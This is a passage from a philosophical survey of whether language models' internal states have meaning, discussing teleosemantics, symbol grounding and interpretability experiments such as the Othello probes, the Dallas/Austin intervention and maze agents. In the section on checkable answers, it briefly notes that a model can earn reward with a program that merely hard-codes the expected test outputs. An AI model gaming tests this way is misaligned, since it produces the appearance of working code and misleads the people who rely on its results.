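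The information comes from people. Hardly anyone has been near enriched uranium, but we can all think about it because we have heard or read about it. What people write depends partly on how things are, so text carries information about the world, and training passes some of it on to the model. But someone who reads about uranium has already seen and handled other metals, whereas everything in a text-trained model comes through people. In a later blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that this is a substantial difference from the biological case, but they think it affects how the model's states acquired their meaning, not whether they have any. In the terms used earlier, the meaning could be intrinsic without being original.

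The condition about function is harder to meet. Suppose a web page says that the capital of Australia is Sydney. During pre-training, a model that predicts "Sydney" there has predicted correctly, so this kind of success doesn't depend on where the capital is. Feedback can make success depend on the facts. Suppose judges always prefer the more accurate of two answers, and training makes the preferred answers more likely. Training then strengthens internal states that carry information about capitals because they help to produce those answers. This gives the states the function of carrying that information, and they fail at it when they lead the model to say "Sydney". A model that makes many mistakes can still have states with this function, just as an alarm can have the function of signalling danger even if most of its warnings are false.

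However, judges reward what they *believe* is accurate. Suppose that in 1,000 comparisons they prefer the truth 950 times and a popular misconception 50 times. The judges' approval explains all 1,000 rewards and accuracy explains only 950, so perhaps the states have the function of tracking what judges will approve. This is the same problem as the frog's, but worse in one respect, because an accurate answer was rewarded in training only if a judge approved of it, while food benefited the frog regardless of anyone's opinion.

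Coelho Mollo and Millière think worries about whether content is determinate are misguided, because they see theories of content as scientific explanations. But whenever a model repeats a misconception that its judges shared, its answer is right under one of the two contents and wrong under the other. A better reply is that the judges usually approved an answer because they had checked the facts, and that the engineers wanted accuracy and chose the judges accordingly. This is plausible, but it makes the content depend partly on the engineers' purposes, as with the coin tester.

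The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is "a relatively marginal procedure" and that it would be odd if it determined whether a model has intentionality, since models were already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière rightly reply that being impressive and having content are separate matters, since quite simple animals have states with content. It also doesn't matter if the useful states existed before fine-tuning, because selection that only maintains a trait can still give it a function.

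Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that pre-training is sometimes enough to give a model's internal states meaning. Suppose there are 1,000 ways of saying that it has rained and 1,000 sentences that might come next. Storing every pair separately takes a million entries. A model with one internal state for rain needs only 2,000 links, 1,000 leading into the state and 1,000 leading out of it. Training a model to predict text therefore favours states that track what the text is about. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect this to produce meaning only in limited domains, above all games, where fixed rules determine which moves can come next. Their main evidence comes from experiments on a model trained on transcripts of the board game Othello.

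Coelho Mollo and Millière's account depends on history, so it faces its own version of the Swampman case. An untrained model with randomly set parameters could happen to match a fully trained one exactly. The two would give the same answers, but Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that only the trained one has states with content, at least until further training gives the other a history. A referee suggested a variant in which the matching model has had pre-training but no feedback, and reached the same parameters by luck. It would then have only the content that pre-training can give. So two identical files could differ in what they represent, and nobody could discover the difference by examining them. How plausible this is depends on how plausible one finds the historical answer to Swampman.

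### Robots, checkable answers and tools

On this account, a body makes a difference only if the training uses it. In a system called SayCan, a language model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps that a robot can carry out. But nobody trained the language model on whether the robot came back with an apple, so the robot's movements gave the model's states no new function. By contrast, Felix Hill and colleagues trained an agent in a virtual room. The agent looked at an unfamiliar object and received the text "This is a dax". The researchers then rewarded it for picking up the dax from among other objects. Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that this agent's states refer to the virtual objects.

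Newer robots are more like Hill's agent than like SayCan. Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series learn from camera images, language, the positions of the robot's parts and its movements. At least some of their internal states persist because they help the robot bring about the right result. These robots are much clearer cases for a theory like Millikan's than a chatbot is, because when a robot acts on a state, the action can go wrong in the world.

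Training on checkable answers also reduces the problem with judges. If a model writes a program to sort lists, and a computer runs it on some test lists, the reward depends on what the program does, not on anyone's opinion of it. There is therefore a stronger case that states carrying information about how the code will behave are about that behaviour rather than about approval. But a model can sometimes earn the reward with a program that merely contains the expected outputs, so one could still say that its states track the tests. This kind of training also mostly concerns numbers and programs, so it does little to connect the word "dog" with dogs.

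Tools give a model information that was never in its training text, such as a weather station's reading of today's temperature. On the account from function, though, access alone isn't enough, because training must also have favoured states that make good use of such readings. Tools also make it less clear what has the content. An agent may write a note to a file, read it later and act on it. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content then belongs to the model, to a part of it, or to the model, memory and tools as a whole. They leave this open, and also whether models represent features of the world for which people have no concepts.

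### Whether words need a speaker's intentions

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have literal meaning only if someone produces them with suitable intentions, and that language models lack such intentions.

Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes she means that, but most people would agree that what she said is false. So her intention, not the most natural interpretation, determines what "bat" means here. Many other expressions raise the same issue, such as the pronouns in "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", where either woman could be wearing the glasses and either could own them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the argument to unambiguous words. Any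 string of letters could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so even an unambiguous word has its meaning fixed only if its user is following one set of conventions and not another.

They don't require anyone to think about conventions. An intention can be implicit, and consist in the fact that a certain concept explains why the person used a certain word. But they argue that language models lack even this, for several reasons:

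- The program that splits text into tokens does so by frequency, so it loses information about which units have meaning.
- "Bat" gets the same vector whether it refers to an animal or to sports equipment.
- The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and has no way of knowing whether its numbers stand for words.
- Training teaches the model to predict tokens, so any implicit beliefs it has are about tokens.

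Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare a chatbot's words to a trail that an ant leaves in the sand and that happens to look like a sentence. They say readers give the words "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker produced them. This pretence can still be a good way to learn things.

The claim about "bat" is true only of the vector with which processing starts, because in later layers the vector depends on the context. Gregor Wiedemann and colleagues tested this in *Does BERT Make Any Sense?* (2019), using sentences in which people had labelled the sense of each ambiguous word. They gave each new occurrence of a word the sense of the labelled occurrence with the nearest vector. This simple method beat the best earlier results on two standard tests. The vectors from BERT, a Google language model, also fell into separate regions for different senses of a word.

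BERT uses the words on both sides of "bat", whereas a typical chatbot's vector for the word can reflect only what came before it. In "A bat is stuck in the window", only "A" comes before "bat", which doesn't show whether the bat is an animal or a cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also discuss a chatbot that is asked whether any mammals can fly and answers that a bat is a mammal and can. They say there is no fact about what "bat" means in this answer. But the question about mammals comes before the answer, so the model's state when it produces "bat" can differ from its state in a conversation about cricket.

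This doesn't refute their conclusion. Separate regions show that the model distinguishes two uses of "bat", but not that either has anything to do with animals. For that, the states need some connection with the world, such as the one Coelho Mollo and Millière describe. If they have that connection, a state that represents the animal and causes the model to produce "bat" comes close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye mean by an implicit intention. Their second premise therefore depends on the claim that the model's internal states have no content, and their other reasons don't establish this. A nerve cell can't detect whether its signals began in the eye or the ear either. Natural selection selects only for reproduction, but it doesn't follow that every animal's states are about offspring.

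### Words that bring their history with them

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that the words in a model's training text are more than shapes, because people have already used them to refer to things. As Hattiangadi and Schoubye retell their example, Lucy has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She repeats this to her teacher. Her statement is about Peano, even though it is false because Kurt Gödel proved the result. Lucy has no true beliefs about Peano and couldn't pick him out, so the name she uses must refer to him because of how other people use it. Mandelkern and Linzen think a language model can refer to Peano in the same way.

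Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with an example from Saul Kripke. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to use it for their pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor. Kripke says that to borrow a name's reference, a speaker must intend to use the name as the person they heard it from did. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that any such intention must be very slight, and that they know of no clear argument that models can't have it.

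Kripke's example of naming a pet aardvark "Napoleon" shows that a word's history isn't enough to fix what it refers to when someone has given it a new use, but not that an intention is needed when nobody has. A model that completes "Napoleon was exiled to" with "Elba" hasn't renamed anything, and its training penalised departures from ordinary usage. Training therefore does some of what Kripke meant the speaker's intention to do, by keeping new uses of a word in line with old ones.

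Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever proposed in 2021 that a name used by a system refers to the main causal source of the information the system received with that name in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model has only one vector for "Muhammad", so the model might refer to the boxer when telling some other Muhammad his credit score. This objection repeats the mistake about "bat". Their better objection is that most effects don't represent their causes. An appeal to function is one way to answer it.

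Grindrod makes such an appeal in a 2024 paper, but he applies it to the model's words rather than its internal states. He argues that a language model reproduces forms of words much as speakers do, so on Millikan's theory of language the words can keep their functions and meaning even if nothing inside the model means anything. This fits the way we read chatbots' answers, without requiring us to settle what the vectors represent. But a machine that picked words at random from a dictionary would also reproduce forms with a history. If it happened to print "The cat is hungry", the words would have their usual meaning, but the machine wouldn't have asserted that a cat was hungry. So the account explains how a chatbot's words can have meaning more easily than it explains how a chatbot can assert something.

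Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare a model with a photocopier, which preserves the meaning of a book without intending anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a model isn't sensitive to meaning, because it would have ended up with the same parameters if English sentences had meant something wildly different but the training text had been exactly the same. This shows that the parameters alone don't determine what the words mean, but a historical theory doesn't require them to. The coin tester's state also changed its meaning when the machine was moved to Panama, though nothing inside it changed. The supposition is also strange, because if "snow" had meant coal, people wouldn't have kept writing that snow is white unless "white" and thousands of other words had changed to match.

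### Whether borrowed grounding is grounding

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025) applies a standard like Taddeo and Floridi's earlier one, which did not allow meaning to be supplied from outside the system. It concludes that language models circumvent the symbol grounding problem without solving it, because they use text that people have already grounded by perceiving things, handling them and holding one another responsible for what they say.

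They present this in category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes structures by the relations between them. For a person's question and background knowledge h, let P_human(h) be the set of propositions that a well-informed person could draw from reliable sources, and P_AI(h) the set that people would read into the model's answer. The answer is sound if P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h). For example, if a model answers "light and carbon dioxide" when asked what photosynthesis needs, the answer is sound even though it leaves out water, but adding "soil" would make it unsound. Their diagram also has an arrow from people to the world, representing experience, and no such arrow from the model.

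Floridi and colleagues define soundness clearly, but their definition doesn't support their conclusion about grounding. The model has no arrow to the world because they drew the diagram that way, and they define the step from the model's output to a proposition as the human reader's. A refusal to answer counts as sound on their definition, so the mathematics doesn't support their claim that a lack of grounding makes false answers inevitable. People whose words are grounded also make false statements.

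Floridi and colleagues mainly argue that any link between a language model and the world depends on links that people made first. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree but deny that this matters, since most people's thoughts about uranium depend on others in the same way. Floridi and colleagues extend their argument to images and robots, because people make photographs, and a robot processes digital representations of what its sensors register. But nobody composes the signals from a robot's camera, and the retina also turns light into signals. Floridi and colleagues answer that people have "experiential access" to the world and robots don't. That makes their objection one about consciousness, so it will persuade only those who already think that meaning requires consciousness.

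Harnad's recent view is close to this but easier to defend. He now distinguishes direct grounding, which comes from one's own experience, from indirect grounding, which comes from descriptions, as with "zebra". Descriptions ultimately rely on directly grounded words, because defining every word by other words would bring back the problem of the circular dictionary. A model trained on text has no directly grounded words, and its answers make sense to us because our words are grounded. Harnad thinks Coelho Mollo and Millière have missed this point.

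The comparison with uranium is weak here because a person's thoughts about uranium rest on other thoughts that the same person grounded directly, whereas a text model's states rest entirely on other people's contact with the world. But the training text also differs from the toy dictionary, which fitted daisies as well as horses, because horses are part of what caused people to write about horses. This causal history rules out daisies if a history that runs through other people can help to fix content. Otherwise, no amount of text will rule them out. Harnad's argument assumes that such a history can't help to fix content, while Coelho Mollo and Millière's works only if it can.

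Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, takes the middle position that models may refer, but only in a derivative way that depends on human language. His new suggestion is that reference is a "referential profile" rather than a single link between a word and a thing. The profile includes the descriptions, distinctions, inferences and corrections that keep a conversation on one subject. We also use such profiles to tell what other people are referring to, since we can't look into their minds. Training on text gives a model a numerical version of these profiles, which explains how it can tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas. A word's history alone doesn't explain this. But Lucy referred to Peano even though she had almost no profile of him, and what she had was false. A rich profile is good evidence that someone is referring to a thing, but reference may not consist in having one.

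### Whether any of this amounts to understanding

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what we gain by showing that a model's states refer if this isn't evidence that the model understands. One gain is that we can explain its errors. A model might answer "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital because it has no state that represents Canberra as the capital, or because it has one that another part of the model doesn't use. We can want to know which explanation is right without thinking that the model understands anything, just as we can explain how cells detect edges without thinking that the cells understand.

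Cappelen and Dever now go much further. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), they argue that advanced language models have beliefs, desires, knowledge, intentions and understanding, though they leave consciousness aside. They start from what the models plainly do, such as answering questions, and refuse to start from a theory of mind or from how the models compute. They reason that something that answers a question typically knows the answer, that anything that knows something believes it, and that anything that acts on its beliefs has intentions. If they are right, Hattiangadi and Schoubye's second premise is false.

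Searle would reject Cappelen and Dever's first step, that chatbots answer questions. The man in the Chinese room also seems to answer questions, as far as anyone outside can tell, without knowing what they are. Cappelen and Dever insist that we speak literally when we say a chatbot answers a question, and in everyday use we do. But we also say that a timetable answers a question, and nobody infers that it has beliefs. A chatbot differs from a timetable in many ways that might matter, such as its ability to use the same fact for many purposes, but the case for its having beliefs would then rest on those differences rather than on the word "answer".

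In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that a model's outputs have only derived intentionality. His reasons are largely Searle's and Harnad's, and he uses them to argue that models cannot be morally responsible. He adds that models learn only statistical regularities, because the quantity that training minimises has nothing to do with truth, and that they never learn from answers they have sampled themselves. This describes pre-training, but in reinforcement learning the model produces its own answers, and the score can depend on whether they are right. His main conclusion doesn't depend on the claim about meaning. He holds that choosing an answer at random from a list of likely ones isn't the same as standing by it, which could be true even if every word of the answer meant exactly what it seems to mean.

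## What experiments on language models' internal states show

Coelho Mollo and Millière's account requires a language model to have internal states that carry information about the world and have the function of carrying it. Researchers can partly test whether a model has such states. They are hard to record in a brain, but anyone with a copy of a model can record every number it computes, change some of them, and see how that affects its output.

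### Information, use and error

An experiment is good evidence of content if it shows that a state carries information about something, that the system uses the information, and that the state can be wrong. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns these conditions into tests. Suppose that BERT, after extra training to judge whether sentences are grammatical, wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". Someone suggests that it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. We could check this as follows:

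- Information. Train a probe, which is a small program that predicts a label such as "noun" or "verb" from the model's activations (the numbers its layers compute for a given text). If the probe does well on new sentences, the activations carry information about the label.
- Use. Change the activations so that probes can no longer tell nouns from verbs, while disturbing other information as little as possible. If the model's judgments get worse in the way we would expect, it was using the information.
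- Error. Take the sentence that the model got wrong, and change the activations until probes read "noun". If the model now accepts the sentence, its state had misrepresented the word.

A probe also gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the activations and the label. If the label is either noun or verb, and both are equally common, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. A probe that always gives the right label a probability of 0.9 has an average log loss of −log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.15 bits, so the activations carry at least 0.85 bits of information about the label.

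Even an accurate probe can't show that a model uses the information the probe finds, since something can carry information without using it, as a tree does in its rings. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) therefore separates the claim that a model forms a representation from the claim that it uses that representation, and says that probing alone can't establish the second. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that probes are directly relevant if representing something just means carrying information about it, but that smoke would then represent fire.

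Interventions also require care. Harding discusses a model that, given the phrase "the man with the children", assigns a probability of 99% to "is" and 1% to "are" as the next word. If removing the information about grammatical number brings both to 50%, the model was using that information. If the model switches to "was", the intervention has disturbed something else. Many experiments instead add information to the activations. They show that later layers respond to the change, but this is slightly weaker evidence that the model normally uses the information, because altered activations might affect the output by a route that ordinary ones don't take.

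*Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves out the test for error, arguing that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers the test redundant. The test matters here because a theory of content has to explain how a state can be false, though both papers may be right that engineers can detect a representation without it.

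Even a state that passes all three tests might represent only a property of the text. For example, the tests can show that a model represents "waltzes" as a noun without showing that it represents anything about dancing. Harding deliberately avoids the grounding problem by letting the researcher decide what task the model is performing.

### The Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own flips the trapped discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model to predict the next move in 20 million games, which a program had generated by choosing legal moves at random. Each game was a list of squares, such as "C4", and the training data included neither the rules nor a description of the board.

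The trained model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To test whether it had merely memorised games, the researchers trained another copy on data with no games that opened on C5, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

They then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probes were wrong about 1.7% of the time. Similar probes on an untrained model were wrong about 25% of the time, so the probes weren't simply computing the board from the list of moves.

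To intervene, the researchers changed the model's activations until the probe's output for one disc switched to the opposite colour, and then let the model continue. If the model was using this information, its predictions should match the legal moves on the altered board. Measured against those moves, the average number of errors in 1,000 positions fell from 2.68 before the change to 0.12 after it. In another 1,000 positions, which no legal game could reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model had never seen a game that led to such a board, so it couldn't have been recalling one.

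The first probes that worked were small neural networks. Linear probes, which only add up weighted activations, did badly until Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed the labels in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. Linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" were right about 75% of the time. Accuracy reached 99.6% with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means the colour of whoever moves next. Adding the vector for "mine" or "yours" to the activations changed the model's moves as effectively as the earlier method.

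This is a small version of the disjunction problem. On any given turn, a disc is "mine" exactly when it is a certain colour. A flexible probe can therefore work out "black" from "mine" and the number of moves played, so its success doesn't show that the model represents black. Nanda and colleagues have better evidence for "mine", since some parts of the model use only the current player's moves and others only the opponent's. But they also found that the board isn't the whole explanation, because from about the middle of the game the model often determined the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where a probe could read the whole board correctly.

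The experiments satisfy the conditions of information and use very well. They come close to showing error, because the researchers made the model's internal states wrong and its moves were then wrong in the same way. Harding's test instead corrects a state that is already wrong. A version of the model trained on championship games predicted illegal moves 5.17% of the time. If correcting its state for one square turned an illegal prediction into a legal one, that would show an error the model had made on its own.

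On a teleosemantic view, there is a strong case that these states have content, since training presumably strengthened them because tracking the board helped to predict moves. It is less clear what they represent. The 20 million games involved no physical discs, so the states may represent only positions in an abstract game.

### Colours, directions, places and dates

Most subjects people write about lack the exact rules of Othello. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) asked whether models trained on ordinary text had learned how colours relate to each other and how directions do. They relied on the models' answers and didn't examine activations. They gave OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 models written examples, such as a grid of zeros with a single 1 in the top right corner and the answer "northeast", or a colour's red, green and blue values and its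 name. The models then had to name directions or colours that the examples had left out.

The models might have seen such grids and colour codes during training, so Patel and Pavlick also used worlds with altered labels. In the "rotated" worlds, every compass direction turned by the same angle, every colour moved together, and left and right changed places. The relations between the words survived, but the words no longer had their usual meanings. In the "random" worlds, the relations were lost too. GPT-3's first answers were right this often:

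| Words left out of the examples | Usual world | Rotated worlds | Random world | Guessing among the domain's words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, up, down, top, bottom | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| 367 colours | 23% | 21% | 11% | Under 1% |

The smaller models did much worse, and the scoring was lenient, since "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red". Still, GPT-3 did far better when the relations were intact, so it had learned something about those relations from text. It did almost as well when "north" pointed east, which suggests that it relied on the relations and used the examples to work out which way each word pointed.

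Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, found that linear probes could read the locations of places, and the dates of events and works, from the activations of models trained on text. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) reused part of their data with Meta's openly available Llama 2-7b. It used 17,381 places in the mainland United States and 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. It fitted probes to half of each set and tested them on the other half. For the years, it let the probes fit a curve through the activations instead of a straight line.

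These probes show that the activations carry information about places and dates. To test whether the model uses that information, someone could shift its internal state for Boston towards the west and check whether its answers about Boston's time zone change to match.

Such a state also might not be about the land. People tend to mention neighbouring cities together, so a model could learn their layout from patterns in text. Gurnee and Tegmark cite a 2012 paper by Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh, which reports that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the spatial structure of Middle-earth. A model could learn that layout too, even though Middle-earth is fictional.

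### Why a matching structure proves little

The philosophical objection to such evidence dates from 1928. Bertrand Russell had suggested that we know only the structure of the physical world. The mathematician Max Newman replied that knowing only its structure would tell us almost nothing, because any collection with enough members can have any structure we like.

Take San Francisco, Denver and Boston, in order from west to east, and three spoons. Pair each city with a spoon, and say that one spoon is "schwest" of another if its city is west of the other's city. The spoons now have the same structure as the cities. In general, if f pairs the members of one collection with those of another, and R is a relation in the first, we can define a relation R′ in the second by

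R′(f(x), f(y)) if and only if R(x, y).

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that resemblance is not enough for representation. Any two things are alike in some respect, and a duke resembles his portrait as much as it resembles him, but only the portrait represents anything.

The probes for places avoid the simplest version of this objection. Researchers fit a probe to half the places, then test whether it can predict where the others are. Nobody could predict a fourth city from a fourth spoon, because "schwest" means nothing until someone has paired the spoons with the cities. So the match between the activations and the country is a real discovery. But the activations also match every accurate map of the country, and perhaps the pattern in which writers mention its cities, so the match doesn't show which of these the activations are about.

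Landau and Keren raise this difficulty for the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. Huh's group found that as models get larger, even those of different types increasingly represent the same inputs as similar, and suggested that the models are converging on the structure of reality. Landau and Keren argue that agreement between models doesn't determine what their states represent. They also cite a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues that corrected for the greater number of chance correlations in larger models. Much of the apparent convergence then disappeared, although some local agreement remained.

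The Othello interventions answer the objection better because they show that the model itself relies on the match between its internal states and the board. The researchers chose the labels for those states, but changing the state for one square altered the moves that depended on that square. Shea calls this kind of relation "exploited". Even so, the model would work equally well for a game with the same rules played with cups on a warehouse floor. We need something besides the model's structure, such as its training history, to say that its states are about Othello and not this other game.

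### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Researchers have made similar interventions in models that people use. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model could have learned to say "Austin" after words like these, or it could work out the answer in two steps, first identifying the state and then its capital. The team trained a second network to approximate the model's calculations using components that are easier to interpret, and found components for Texas that helped to produce the answer. When they suppressed these and activated the corresponding ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

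This intervention shows that the model uses these components, and it answers the structural objection in the same way as the Othello work. It doesn't quite show that the components represent the US state of Texas. Components that represented only the word "Texas" and the words that usually accompany it would presumably also lead from "Dallas" to "Austin". How people came to write about Texas could be a reason to think the components represent the place, but the intervention alone isn't.

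### Grounding one word in another

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, studied how a connection between words and scenes develops during training. They used transcripts of conversations with young children, which include notes about what is happening. Each word had one code in the notes and another in speech, so nothing linked "book" in a note to "book" in speech when training began.

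One experiment tested 100 nouns by measuring the model's surprisal at the correct spoken word, which is the prediction error that training reduces. When a note mentioned a book, surprisal at the spoken word "book" fell over the course of training. When the note mentioned a different object, surprisal stayed much higher. At first, the benefit of a matching note was largest for nouns that often appeared in both the notes and the speech. The benefit later grew, even as its link to how often the two forms occurred together weakened.

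The researchers then identified a few attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier words to later ones, which linked the word in the note to the place where the model predicted speech. Switching these heads off raised average surprisal from 4.77 to 5.62, while switching off the same number of other heads barely changed it (4.76), which shows that the model was using the connection.

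Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this text-only experiment can be seen as a study of "symbol binding", or how symbols become connected to each other. Because a person wrote the notes and both forms of "book" are symbols, that seems a better description than the paper's title, which overstates what this experiment shows.

The effect was similar but smaller when photographs replaced the notes. A separate network, trained on images without text, turned each photograph into vectors. The heads carried information from the part of the photograph that showed the object, and switching them off made predictions worse, as before. This is closer to what Harnad had in mind, since light from real objects helped to produce the photographs. But the model never acted on the objects, and its training rewarded it only for predicting what people said about the photographs.

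### Information that a model doesn't act on

*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) describes a case in which the information a model has differs from the information it uses. A person tells a model about something they have made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either praise or criticism. The message always ends with the same words, "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Only the sentence before these words shows which response the person wants.

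In all six models in the main experiment, probes identified which response the person wanted with almost perfect accuracy, even when the sentence used wording they hadn't been trained on. A program that only counted words did no better than chance. When the model had to infer the wish from a clue, such as the birdhouse being a birthday present, the probes were still right 87–95% of the time. The word-counting program was right 65% of the time, so part of the probes' success might come from the wording.

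Yet three of the models often offered advice to people who wanted praise. They respected the wish in only 57–65% of cases, compared with 82–93% for the other three. Adding a suitable vector to the weaker models' activations raised their scores to 85–98%.

Kwon concludes that models represent what people want more reliably than they act on it. But by Harding's standard, information is a representation for a task only if the model uses it for that task. The activations may have been used in pre-training, since knowing what a writer wants helps to predict the replies people write. In support of this, probes also succeeded on two models that had only been pre-trained. Such a use would be a reason to call the activations a representation even where the chatbot ignores them, but the experiment doesn't establish that it occurred.

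It is also unclear what the added vector means. It made two of the models criticise far less often when people had explicitly asked for criticism, with the rate falling from 77% to 7% in one and from 80% to 12% in the other. The vector might mean "this person wants praise" or "don't criticise". Kwon argues for the first, because the vector is almost at right angles to the direction that best predicts whether the model gives feedback. It may be another signal that both describes and instructs. For a different pair of wishes, sympathy or practical help, random vectors worked about as well as the learned one, so in that case the study shows that the information is present but not that the models use it.

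### A wrong map and a wrong turn

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers the best opportunity to observe a model's own errors. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a written plan of a maze and asked it to reach a goal one step at a time. Before each move, they used probes to read a map of the maze from the model's activations. These rough maps labelled up to about 75% of the squares correctly and usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions, but they were poor at locating walls.

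On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the decoded one. So the model may have misrepresented the maze and chosen sensibly given that mistake, like a person who takes a wrong turn because they misremember a street.

The evidence for this is suggestive but incomplete. Some of the agreement is probably due to chance, because there are only four possible moves and more than one may be right. Across maze sizes, the model's moves also fitted the true maze better than the decoded one (about 87% versus 83%). Arghal and colleagues attribute this to the probes, which had to pick one square as the goal even when the activations suggested several. But the written maze was still in the model's input, so the model might have used that instead of the decoded map.

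The interventions don't yet show that the decoded map caused the model's wrong turns. Replacing activations in a single layer had no effect. Replacing them in every layer changed the model's moves, but only when done at the words describing the maze or just before the answer. Harding's test would be to correct the map and see whether the next move improved.

### How the four positions interpret the results

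Searle could accept all these results without changing his mind. Probes and interventions reveal causes inside a machine, and he never denied that computers have internal causes. A man in the Chinese room could do all the calculations by hand, including the researchers' changes, without learning that any of them concerned Texas or a birdhouse. On his view, the researchers supply the labels for the model's internal states, and the results are not evidence for or against intrinsic intentionality.

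The results matter more to the other positions. Teleosemanticists want to know what information training favoured and which parts of the model use it. Dennett asks whether treating the model as having beliefs predicts what it does, and interventions on its internal states make that test more demanding. Harnad asks whether the model's symbols connect to anything besides other symbols.

| Result | Teleosemantics | Dennett | Harnad | Searle |
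|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello board decoded and altered | Strong evidence of content, though perhaps only about an abstract game | A real pattern, which predicts moves even on impossible boards | Lists of moves connected with other symbols | No bearing |
| Colours and directions | Learned relations, with nothing to fix what they are about | A weak pattern, since most answers were wrong | Much like his dictionary, with written examples in place of experience | No bearing |
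| Places and dates | Information, but probes alone don't show use | Supports crediting the model with beliefs if it predicts the model's answers | At most indirect grounding, through people's descriptions | No bearing |
| Dallas, Texas and Austin | Use shown; the history of training must explain why it is about the place | Good reason to say that the model knows where Dallas is | At most indirect grounding | No bearing |
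| Words linked to notes and photographs | Use shown; the photographs make reference to objects more plausible | A reliable pattern in one narrow task | The photographs are a step towards his detectors, but without a robot | No bearing |
| What a person wants | Information in all six models, but not always use | Predicts some models' replies better than others' | Words connected with other words | No bearing |
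| Maze decoded from activations | A possible case of error, if the map guides the moves | A false belief would explain many of the wrong turns | A written maze, which the model never sees or walks through | No bearing |
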